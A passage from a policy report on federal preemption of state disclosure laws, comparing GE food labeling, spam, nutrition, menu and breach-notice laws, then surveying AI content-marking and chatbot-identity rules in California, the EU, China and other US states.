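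The ruling left intact the printed text and symbol options, the 5 percent allowance and the ban on different state labels. Even the unlawful provisions stayed in effect until the district court could decide when they should end.

*USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs wanted all the unlawful provisions to end on January 1, 2028. The department accepted that date for the refined-food exemption but wanted another year for the provisions on codes and text messages, arguing that companies needed to know which foods required disclosure before they redesigned their labels. It also called its error on refined foods "minor" and suggested that it could adopt the same rule again.

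On August 3, 2026, the district court set January 1, 2028, as the deadline for the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) to replace all of the provisions at issue. Neeley (2026) reports in *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* that the new rules must make clear that a QR code alone is not enough. The law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* says that if the USDA misses the deadline, companies will have to follow what remains of the 2018 rule.

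The department planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and finish it by the end of the year. It expected to propose new rules on electronic disclosure in spring 2027, after another study of whether shoppers can use it. Agri-Pulse's *USDA's decade-long struggle on GMO labeling lands in Trump administration's lap* reported that an earlier plan would have ended the separate text-message option and required the symbol or approved wording beside any digital link. The department had aimed to publish that proposal in December 2025, so its schedule has slipped by more than a year.

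### Three products under the changing rules

Suppose a shop sells canned sweet corn, beet sugar and soybean oil, all made from GE crops. The disclosure each product needs depends on which rules apply:

| Product | Act 120 | 2018 rule, in force until 2028 | From January 1, 2028, if no new rule replaces the old provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned sweet corn | Printed words | Words, symbol, code or text-message number | Words or symbol |
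| Beet sugar | Printed words | None, if records show that modified material is undetectable | Words or symbol, if the sugar contains any modified material |
| Soybean oil | Printed words | None, if records show that modified material is undetectable | Words or symbol, if the oil contains any modified material |

The labeling requirement for the corn changes least because canning leaves the kernels largely intact, with their DNA still inside. Act 120 required a disclosure and so does the 2018 rule, although until 2028 the company can require shoppers to scan a code to see the federal one.

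The department's exemption removed the labels from the sugar and the oil, and the court's ruling does not automatically restore them. The statute still covers a food only if it contains modified genetic material, so sugar refined until none remains falls outside the definition even without the exemption. Haynes Boone advises companies to plan for a disclosure if they cannot show that the material is absent, and to keep records of how sensitive their tests are.

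A new threshold could also lead to different outcomes for the two products. If the department exempted food with less than a certain amount of modified DNA, a highly purified sugar might qualify while a less refined oil did not. The 2018 rule could already require disclosure for such an oil if ordinary tests found modified DNA in it.

### Was the federal standard weaker?

For a shopper in Vermont, the federal standard was weaker than the state's law in most ways that mattered. It covered fewer ingredients, used a less familiar word and let companies leave the information off the visible part of the package. It also removed the threat of daily fines. Vermonters gained coverage of some foods containing meat, but this mattered much less than losing labels on sugar and oil.

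For a shopper in Ohio, even an imperfect federal disclosure was an addition, because no law had required GE labels there before. A national law that gives less information can still inform more people than a stronger law in one small state. Ohio shoppers might have seen some GE labels anyway, since General Mills and several other large companies had decided to use Vermont's wording nationwide. But those companies could have changed their minds, and Vermont couldn't regulate packages sold only in other states.

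Uniformity was one of the federal law's aims. ArentFox Schiff's *California Federal Court Substantially Upholds Bioengineered Food Disclosure* quotes the law's declared purpose of creating a "mandatory uniform national disclosure standard" while preempting state and local requirements. Companies got one rule for the whole country, but shoppers got less uniformity because two brands of the same food could disclose the same fact differently, one with a printed sentence and the other with a code.

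There is also a reasonable argument for exempting highly refined ingredients. Sugar from a GE beet is chemically much the same as sugar from a conventional one, and a label could lead shoppers to imagine a difference in the food. But this argument overlooks shoppers who want to know how farmers grew the crop, information that Vermont's label provided.

It is therefore fair to call the federal standard weaker than Act 120 in what it required for most products, though it applied to far more people. Congress allowed codes and left out fines. The exemption for refined foods came largely from the department, and the Ninth Circuit found that the department's grounds for it did not justify it under the statute. The preemption clause made that exemption harder to correct. For years, no state could require labels on the sugar and oil the department had exempted, and states will still be unable to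 do so if a new threshold exempts them again.

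## What Congress did with other state disclosure laws

Vermont's GE labeling law might have been an unusual case. Congress has faced similar choices about email advertising, nutrition labels, menu calorie counts and data breach notices. It set a ceiling on state rules for email, nutrition labels and menus, but only the email law was clearly weaker than the state law that prompted it. Congress has never passed a general law on breach notices, and every state now has its own.

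### Email advertising

California had regulated unsolicited email since 1998. Advertisers had to put "ADV:" in the heading and give recipients a way to stop further messages, according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. On September 23, 2003, the governor signed a replacement law. FindLaw's *California Enacts Country's Toughest SPAM Legislation* described it as much more restrictive than any other state's. From January 1, 2004, an advertiser would need the recipient's direct consent or an existing business relationship.

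Marketers "aggressively lobbied Congress" to preempt California's spam law before it took effect, according to Archie's *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, sixteen days before the California law was due to take effect. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributes the act's strong industry support to preemption.

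The federal law, CAN-SPAM, lets businesses email people without permission until the recipient opts out. If 50 unfamiliar shops wanted to email ads to someone in California, the state law would have forbidden it, but CAN-SPAM allows it, and the recipient has to opt out 50 times.

*Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) counted 36 states with laws on commercial email. Only California and Delaware required consent, but 22 states required a label such as "ADV" at the start of the subject line. CAN-SPAM displaced both kinds of rule. It requires a clear notice that a message is an advertisement, but the notice can go outside the subject line and has no standard wording. Software could have filtered out every message marked "ADV", much as it could search for an embedded marker in an AI-generated image. It cannot reliably find a notice that each sender words differently.

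CAN-SPAM also lets internet providers sue, but not recipients. Ford argues that the law is weak because Congress did not regard all unsolicited email as bad. The Senate committee behind the bill cited a marketing association's finding that 37 percent of consumers surveyed had bought something because of such email.

The U.S. Code preserves state laws to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in commercial email. This exception saved 32 states' bans on practices such as misleading subject lines and false return addresses, but not the "ADV" labels, even though they helped people recognize advertisements. If Congress wrote a similar exception into an AI law, Maine's rule against misleading customers about chatbots might survive, but a requirement to label every AI-generated image might not.

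The loss of California's law may have made little difference. Spammers often forged their addresses or worked from overseas, so any law was hard to enforce. Ford cites a security company's finding that only 1 percent of spam complied with CAN-SPAM seven months after it took effect.

### Nutrition labels and safety warnings

Thirteen years earlier, Congress had limited what states could require on food labels and had set a much more demanding federal rule. The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* required most packaged food to list its serving size, calories, fat, sodium, sugars and other nutrients. States could no longer require nutrition labels that were "not identical" to the federal one, and Congress later used the same phrase for GE food.

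The 1990 act protected shoppers from a long gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on differing state nutrition labels took effect only when the federal regulations did, according to the U.S. Code (2023). If the government missed its two-year deadline for final regulations, the proposed ones would automatically take their place. The 2016 law on GE food had no such safeguard.

States also kept some power under the 1990 act. They could help enforce the federal rules, and they could ask permission to keep a different labeling rule if it met a need for information that the federal rules did not, was compatible with federal law, and did not unduly burden interstate commerce. The National Academies described the new federal requirements as a "comprehensive and undoubtedly costly revamping of food labels". A federal limit on state labeling rules can therefore come with a large increase in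 what companies must disclose.

Congress exempted state warnings about food safety from this ceiling. The exemption protected Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure that requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. In March 2006 the House passed a bill to preempt state food warnings that were not identical to federal ones (Food Processing, *Food Safety Warnings*). At a Senate committee hearing that July, the chairman pointed out that nutrition, health-claim and allergen labels were already uniform (Senate HELP Committee, *The National Uniformity for Food Act*, 2006). The bill never became law.

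The exemption does not protect every warning. In a case about nicotine patches, the California Supreme Court held that a federal requirement overrides a Proposition 65 warning that directly conflicts with it. The court added that the FDA could prohibit even a literally true warning if it would mislead consumers. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to breakfast cereal in 2018. Cooking grain produces acrylamide, a chemical covered by Proposition 65, but the appeals court held that a warning would conflict with the federal policy of encouraging people to eat whole grains.

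States are still trying to use the power Congress left them. *State Regulation of Food Additives and Chemicals* (2025), from CHLPI, a health-law center at Harvard, lists warning labels for certain additives among the common types of state food bill in 2025. Vermont would have struggled to defend its GE label as a safety warning.

### Calorie counts on menus

The 1990 act exempted restaurants from nutrition labeling, and New York City tried to impose its own requirement. In December 2006 its Board of Health adopted a rule requiring restaurants that already published calorie information voluntarily to put it on their menus and menu boards, according to the court's opinion in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health*. The restaurant industry sued, and a federal district court held that the 1990 act preempted the rule, as Public Citizen's *New York State Restaurant Ass'n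 v. New York Department of Health* explains. Congress had left states free to require nutrition labels in restaurants, but not to set their own rules for nutrition claims restaurants chose to make.

The city then required calorie counts from every chain with 15 or more outlets nationwide, whether or not the chain had published them before. A federal appeals court upheld this version in February 2009. *Second Circuit Upholds NYC Regulation Mandating Calorie Disclosure in Restaurants* (Carvajal, 2009) notes that the judges relied partly on a brief from the FDA.

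Congress required calorie counts nationwide in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. It also barred states from requiring more, but only for chains with 20 or more locations that share a name and sell much the same food. New York must therefore follow the federal rule for a chain with 25 outlets, but can set its own rule for a chain with 17, unless that chain opts into the federal one.

The federal law's requirements were not clearly weaker than New York City's, and they covered the whole country. But the FDA had delayed the law three times by August 2017, when the Trump administration backed trade groups that were suing the city for enforcing its own updated rule sooner, Fortune (2017) reported. The groups argued that the city could not enforce its requirements on chains covered by the federal law until the FDA's compliance date of May 2018, according to FDA Law Blog's *Restaurants and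 Convenience Stores Take NYC to Court Over Menu Labeling Requirements*. The lawsuit ended in a settlement that Steptoe, the groups' law firm, called "highly favorable".

### Data-breach notices

California passed the first breach-notice law in 2002, and it took effect the next year. It required a business that discovered a breach to tell any California resident whose unencrypted personal information an intruder had probably acquired. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005) reports that observers credited the law with forcing two large data companies, ChoicePoint and LexisNexis, to disclose breaches.

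The ChoicePoint breach affected 163,000 people and prompted other states to act, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). Stevens reported in *Data Security* (2006) that 22 states had enacted data security laws by December 2005. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to adopt a breach-notice law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the result is effectively a nationwide rule with variations.

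State breach notification laws do vary. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) found that only 20 states set a numerical deadline for telling consumers. Most of the others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". California replaced its vague standard with a 30-day deadline in 2025.

For two decades, Congress has considered replacing these laws. Three bills with different preemption terms were pending by May 2005. One House bill would have reduced protection for Californians while increasing it in states with weaker laws, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *Critics call House bill a step in erosion of consumer laws*. In 2018, two House members circulated a draft that would have preempted stronger state laws, to the dismay of state attorneys general, the National Law Review reported.

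Congress could still override the states. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican privacy bill, would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*. The law firm Paul Weiss warns in *The SECURE Data Act* that this could eliminate many state-law claims over data breaches. But Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely to pass that year.

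### Comparing the five cases

The table compares these four cases and GE food on the six conditions that made the override of Vermont's law possible. Some entries are judgments, and "unclear" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| | GE food (2016) | Email (2003) | Nutrition labels (1990) | Menus (2010) | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What Congress did** | Ceiling | Ceiling, except for laws against deception | Ceiling, except for safety warnings | Ceiling for chains of 20 or more | No general law |
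| **Weaker than state or city rules?** | Yes, for most products | Yes | Probably not | Similar, but years late | Does not apply |
| **One national market** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Fixed deadline** | July 1, 2016 | January 1, 2004 | None evident | None evident | None evident |
| **More states about to follow** | Yes, but fewer by 2016 | 36 already had laws | States already had differing rules | Likely | All 50 eventually did |
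| **United industry** | Mostly | Marketers wanted preemption | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Compromise some advocates accepted** | Yes | Little sign of one | Unclear | Unclear | None reached |
| **Enough votes** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Breach notices differ most clearly from the other cases in how easily companies can follow a different rule in each state. A company that has lost customer records usually knows where those customers live, so it can send one letter to Californians and another to Texans. A cereal maker cannot easily control which boxes reach Vermont, and an advertiser often cannot tell from an email address which state its owner lives in. Menus fall in between, since a chain can put up a different board in each city.

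The spread of state laws does not explain the overrides. Breach-notice laws survived even after every state had one, while Congress overrode Vermont's GE labeling law though no other state had followed it. Congress did not need advocates' support to override state laws either. Ford describes wide disappointment with CAN-SPAM among antispam activists, some of whom called it the "YOU-CAN-SPAM Act". Every federal law needs enough votes, so having them does little to explain why Congress overrides one state law and leaves another alone.

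A fixed deadline may help explain why some federal replacements are weaker. GE food and email were the only two cases in which companies were trying to escape a strict state rule before a known date, and the only two in which the federal law required clearly less. Companies facing a deadline have a strong reason to accept almost any federal law that removes the state rule, and the public has had little or no experience yet of what it would lose. But with only two cases, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

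These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often state laws survive. The conditions came from Vermont's experience, so the GE food case was bound to fit them. Breach notices are the only case of the five in which Congress passed no general law, and anything unique to them could look like the reason it didn't.

A different selection of laws might have made overrides look less common. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) finds that most federal privacy laws, including those on children's data and health records, set minimum standards that states can exceed. For example, federal law lets banks share certain customer information with outside companies unless the customer objects, but California and Vermont require the customer's permission first. The main exception is the credit-reporting law, which Congress amended in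 1996 to prevent conflicting state rules.

### How often Congress preempts the states

In *Both Democrats and Republicans care about 'states' rights'*, political scientists SoRelle and Walker (2017) examined every federal law from 1990 to 2012 that preempted state power. They report that about 6 percent of the federal laws enacted between 2000 and 2009 preempted the states, up from about 3.5 percent in the previous decade. These figures do not give the odds that Congress will override a particular state law, because they leave out the state laws that Congress did not preempt.

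The two parties preempted states at similar rates but in different ways. When Democrats controlled the House, 57 percent of preemption laws were floors, meaning minimum standards that states could exceed, compared with 33 percent under Republicans. Among public health and consumer safety preemption laws, the shares were 75 percent and 36 percent. *Partisan Preemption* (2016), the study that produced these counts, concludes that Democrats tend to use preemption to guarantee a minimum of protection and Republicans to limit regulation.

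The nutrition and menu laws only partly fit this pattern. Democrats controlled the House when Congress passed them, and both laws set ceilings on what states could require, but they also created substantial national disclosure requirements. Republicans controlled the House when Congress passed CAN-SPAM and the federal food standard, which were weaker than the leading state laws. Four laws are too few to show that party control explains the difference, and the food standard passed with votes from both parties.

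## What AI disclosure laws now require

California has the most detailed state law on AI content labels. Since September 30, 2026, it has relied on embedded markers, which people need software to read. State laws on chatbot identity instead require a notice in ordinary words and differ mainly in when a company has to give it.

### California's AI Transparency Act

The act began as SB 942, which the governor approved in September 2024. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), it applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users and were open to the public in California. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, video or audio. The companies had three main duties:

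- **Visible label:** They had to offer users the option of adding a clear notice that the content was AI-generated.
- **Embedded marker:** They had to put hidden data in every image, video or audio file their systems created. The data had to give the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier.
- **Checking tool:** They had to provide a free public tool that showed whether their own system had created or altered a file.

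Suppose someone uses a large company's image generator to make a picture of a flooded street. The company must offer a visible label, which the person can decline, but it must add the marker either way. A stranger who sees the picture online can upload it or paste a link into the company's checking tool, which will report any marker it finds but cannot reveal who made the picture.

The visible label gave little protection against deliberate deception, because a person who wanted to pass off the picture as real would decline it. The marker was harder to avoid, but it helped only people suspicious enough to check. The act also requires no marker on text, including AI-written news articles.

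A company that breaks the act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Going 30 days without a checking tool could cost $150,000. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for these penalties. Vermont's maximum fine for unlabeled food was only $1,000 a day, but it applied to each product, so a company with 50 unlabeled products could have owed $50,000 a day.

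*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes three other California laws that cover election material. One requires campaigns to disclose that AI altered their materials. Courts have blocked the other two, which dealt with deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people or events).

### Duties on platforms and device makers

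SB 942 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to August 2. Two attorneys cited by ComplexDiscovery wrote that the delay was meant to put California on the same schedule as the European Union.

AB 853 also extended the act beyond the companies that make AI systems. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required markers. From January 1, 2028, manufacturers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must design new devices to embed a marker by default, as far as technically feasible. The marker will include the manufacturer, the device and the time of the recording.

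A marker added by a camera gives viewers some evidence that a photograph is real. This is useful because the absence of an AI marker proves little. A picture without one might be a real photograph, an image from an AI system that added no marker, or an AI image whose marker someone removed.

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must also check content for provenance data, which records where a file came from and how it has changed. These platforms are social media sites, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. If the data shows that content was generated or substantially altered by AI, the platform's interface must indicate this, name the AI system and let users inspect the details. Platforms also may not knowingly strip the data from a file if they can feasibly keep it.

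California revised these duties before they took effect. AB 2713 (text at CalMatters, 2026) became law on September 30, 2026. It limits platforms' duties to provenance data that follows or is compatible with widely adopted standards, and it does not require them to display personal information. If a platform meets the inspection duty by letting users download provenance data, the format must make the data hard to attach to an unrelated file. Otherwise, someone could copy the data from a real photograph to a fake.

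### How SB 1000 changed the act

SB 1000 became law on the same day as AB 2713 and took effect immediately. The table draws on the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026) and on a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

| | From August 2, 2026 | From September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any generative AI system open to the public in California |
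| Visible label | Companies must offer it as an option | Not required |
| Embedded marker | Names the company and system, and gives the version, time and identifier | Also states whether the system created or altered the content |
| Minor edits, such as cropping | No specific exemption | Exempt |
| Checking tool | The company's own | The company's own, or another organization's tool that meets the same rules |
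| Exempt products | Certain games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences | Certain games, and assistive technology until 2029 |

Removing the user threshold greatly widened the act's coverage. A start-up whose voice generator had 40,000 monthly users was exempt in August but covered in October. But SB 1000 requires a marker only to the extent technically feasible, so companies can argue that they could not have added one. Developers who license their systems to other companies must act if they know that a licensee has disabled the markers, but they don't have to check for this.

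The exemption for assistive technology responds to a concern from Disability Rights California, an advocacy group. Some people who cannot speak use AI voices in everyday conversation, and the group argued that a marker could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal that they have a disability. When the exemption ends in 2029, the marker will have to indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology.

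California removed the visible label from the law less than two months after it took effect. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic". The legislature also found that when a visible label and an embedded marker conflict, people lose trust in information about where the content came from and in the authenticity of the people and institutions it shows. TechNet, a technology trade group, considered visible labels unfeasible and welcomed the change. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels were the easiest way for consumers to learn quickly where content came from.

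Becker's argument also applies to the system California kept. Once platforms display a notice on content with an AI marker, users may assume that everything without a notice is real. Markers added by cameras could reduce this problem, but the requirement covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward, and people will keep using older devices for years.

California's change resembles what happened to GE food labels, since both replaced a disclosure people could see with one they might have to look up. But California changed its own law without Congress overriding it, and the visible label it gave up had been optional for users. SB 1000 also had no registered opposition when the Assembly committee considered it in June, and it brought many more companies under the act.

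### Early compliance

Many companies were not ready when the act took effect. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WITNESS, a human rights organization, examined thirteen companies that appeared to meet California's original user threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven did not seem to have a dedicated public checking tool. Only one of the other companies' tools correctly identified all the images made by its own company's generator.

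Indicator wrote that the missing tools seemed to break the law, but this was a journalistic assessment, not a court ruling. The test also covered only well-known companies with large audiences. Smaller developers, which SB 1000 has since brought under the act, may have fewer resources to build a tool, although they can now direct users to someone else's.

The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reported that Meta, TikTok and other large technology companies had introduced AI content detectors in recent months.

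An audit from before the new laws applied illustrates why California also regulates platforms. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. An Adobe executive who works on a common standard for markers told Indicator that platforms often read the data in them but sometimes use it only internally, which means users may not see the information even when a marker works as designed.

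Gonzalez reported in Compliance Week that Washington State planned requirements similar to California's, starting in January 2027, and that observers expected Oregon and New York to follow.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. They distinguish between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. For example, an advertising agency that uses another company's video generator is a deployer. The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties of providers and deployers.

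Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text so that software can recognize them, and must provide a means of detection. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check an AI-drafted article can therefore publish it without a label.

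The deepfake rule requires an agency to label a fake celebrity in an advertisement, but it does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, such as a teenager who shares a fake video with friends. Article 50 also does not require platforms to label what other people post, although the Commission encourages them to preserve markers. California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, will require large platforms to tell users what the markers show, but it places no duty on the person who posts a deepfake.

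Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add markers. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. These maximums are far above California's $5,000 a day.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. By November 18, 2026, it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The code generally requires providers to combine several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If editing removes one marker, another may remain. But WITNESS (2026), which contributed to the groups that drafted the code, objects that the code leaves the most meaningful safeguards optional.

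### China's labeling rules and a common design

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content that could confuse or mislead the public, and embedded markers in files. A provider may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

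Chinese platforms must also check what users upload, and the notice they add depends on the evidence:

- If the file has an AI marker, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no marker but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a marker nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, the notice says that it suspects AI generation.

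These categories partly address Becker's concern about a binary signal because they let a platform express uncertainty. But detectors can be wrong, so a platform may place a notice of suspicion on a real photograph.

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label when content is made or published | Not required | Deepfakes and some text | Content that could mislead the public |
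| Embedded marker | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio and text |
| Public means of checking | Required | Required | Not required |
| Platforms must notify viewers | From January 2027, if the file has a standard marker | No | Yes, including in some cases without a marker |

A company could probably design one image generator whose files satisfied all three sets of rules. It would add a visible label by default, embed every piece of information that any of the three requires, and offer a free checking tool. California no longer requires the visible label but allows it. Each file might need two sets of hidden data, because China has its own technical standard and California requires markers to work with widely recognized industry standards.

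California and the EU have deliberately made their disclosure rules more similar. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, reports that the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules said those rules were aligned with California's act. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the two laws as creating a de facto global standard intended to avoid a patchwork of rules.

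A common design would not fulfill every duty, because the company behind a generator cannot make a Chinese platform check uploads or a European advertiser keep the label on a deepfake. The design could also add labels that some customers do not want and the law does not require, such as an AI notice across a California architect's drawing for a client. The company could instead add visible labels only where the law requires them, since software can change its settings by location more easily than a cereal maker can print separate boxes for Vermont.

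### Embedded markers and QR codes

An embedded marker has the same basic weakness as a QR code on food, because people have to look for the disclosure. The marker doesn't inform someone who scrolls past a fake photograph without checking for it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can comply with Article 50 even if most viewers never learn that AI made a picture. The article requires providers to inform people by the time they are first exposed to AI content. For embedded markers, the Commission interprets this as the moment when a person who wants to verify the content opens a detection tool. Viewers are more likely to learn that a deepfake is AI-made, because the deployer must also label it visibly.

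California's rules don't require a company's tool to recognize content from other companies' systems. Someone who did not know where a picture came from might have to try the tools of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and others in turn. Checking several images this way can be as tedious as scanning several cereal boxes. SB 1000 allows companies to solve this problem by sharing a tool that works across their systems.

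Markers have an advantage over food codes because software can read a marker once and show the result to everyone. If a million people see an AI-generated picture on a social media site and one in a thousand checks it, only 1,000 learn that AI made it. If the site reads the marker and displays a notice, all one million can see the notice. A supermarket could scan every food code and put up a sign, but the federal food standard does not require this.

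Whether people notice the platform's message will depend on its design. California requires platforms to make the information "clearly and conspicuously available" but lets them choose the exact form. A line of text above a picture would work much like Vermont's printed label, while a small icon that users had to tap for an explanation would be closer to the QR code.

Markers are also easier to remove than codes printed on a box. In its analysis, the California Assembly committee warned that screenshots, file compression and image editors could strip some watermarks, which are markers hidden in the content. It also warned that someone could discredit a real photograph by running it through an AI system that returned it almost unchanged but with an AI watermark. Food labels face less of this kind of tampering because the company that makes the food also controls the package.

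SB 1000 requires companies to use compatible formats for AI markers because, as with the "ADV" labels on email, software cannot read them reliably otherwise.

### When a chatbot has to identify itself

Many chatbot bills cover more than disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, including proposals on age checks, testing, advertising, data collection and harmful content. Its tracker lists a Michigan bill, SB 760, that had passed one chamber with age checks and limits on what chatbots could show minors, but did not require regular identity notices. The count therefore reflects legislators' interest in chatbots but doesn't measure how many conflicting notices companies must give.

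California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, made it illegal to use a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A person who clearly disclosed the bot was not liable. The law did not require a notice on every automated account.

Utah passed its disclosure law in 2024 and revised it in 2025. A business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions must disclose it when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked during certain high-risk interactions. These include interactions that collect sensitive information to give personal medical advice. Separate rules require mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a person starts using them.

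Requiring disclosure only when a customer asks spares customers repeated notices, but it protects only those who already suspect they are talking to a chatbot. Maine's law and California's SB 243, a companion-chatbot law that the California Governor's Office (2025) announced in October 2025, instead require disclosure when a reasonable person would be misled. Customers don't have to ask, but companies have to judge how their chatbots appear to other people.

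New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, leaves less to judgment. Companies must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though they need not do this more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. SB 243 has a similar three-hour rule for users the company knows are minors, and its reminders must also encourage them to take a break.

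Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots to inform people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers could qualify, but a public customer-service chatbot generally would not.

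| Law | When the notice is due | Whom it protects | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, 2019 | When a bot would otherwise be used to deceive someone about a purchase or a vote | Buyers and voters | No special enforcer; general unfair-competition law applies |
| Utah, as revised in 2025 | When a consumer asks, or at the start of certain high-risk professional services | Consumers and clients | State consumer protection division |
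| Maine, 2025 | When a reasonable consumer might be misled | Consumers | Attorney general, and some consumers who lose money |
| New York, 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Users of AI companions | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, 2025 | When a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Users of companion chatbots | Injured users, through lawsuits |
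| EU Article 50 | By the start, unless the use of AI is obvious | People who interact with AI | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |

Suppose an adult spends seven hours talking to a companion chatbot advertised as AI. New York would require a notice at the start and again after three and six hours. California might require none, because a reasonable person would already know that the companion was a machine. If the company knew that the user was 15, California would require it to disclose that the chatbot was AI and give reminders after three and six hours. Utah's general rule would apply only if the conversation was part of a consumer transaction and the user asked whether the chatbot was AI.

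The Commission gives more detailed advice than these state laws on what makes a notice adequate. One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions will not, nor will calling the chatbot an "assistant", since a human can be an assistant too. Companion chatbots and services that give financial or health advice are likely to need reminders, though the Commission warns that people may stop noticing messages that appear too often.

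The guidelines extend the same duty to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people with some independence. If an agent emails a stranger to arrange a meeting, the email could have an AI label at the top. Developers may not know whom an agent will contact, so the Commission advises them to design it to identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

### From notices to other protections

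California's main chatbot law of 2026, SB 1119, goes well beyond identity notices by requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 10. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

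Private lawsuits can make a law harder to ignore because they don't depend on a public agency having the time or money to act. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation seek at least $1,000 per violation. Under New York's law, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue. This difference could matter to companies even where the two laws require nearly the same notices.

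A company could meet most state notice requirements by telling every user at the start of each conversation that a machine is answering, repeating the notice every three hours, and confirming this whenever someone asks. For minors in California, it would also suggest taking a break. Some users would get more notices than their state requires, but the company would not need a different chatbot for each state. Audits, age checks and limits on content are harder to standardize because they can require changes to how the chatbot works and whom it serves.

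## Attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have made several attempts to limit state AI laws. Most targeted rules other than disclosure laws, such as those on how companies build and test powerful AI systems, and would affect disclosure laws only partly or by accident. The KIDS Act, a child-safety bill that the House passed in June 2026, deals with disclosure directly. It would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors and would let states require more. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

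### The 2025 moratorium and the executive order

The first and broadest attempt was in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The ban would have covered state laws on content labels and chatbot notices, and the bill included no federal disclosure rule to replace them. Senate supporters turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money and tried to shorten it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then proposed removing it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

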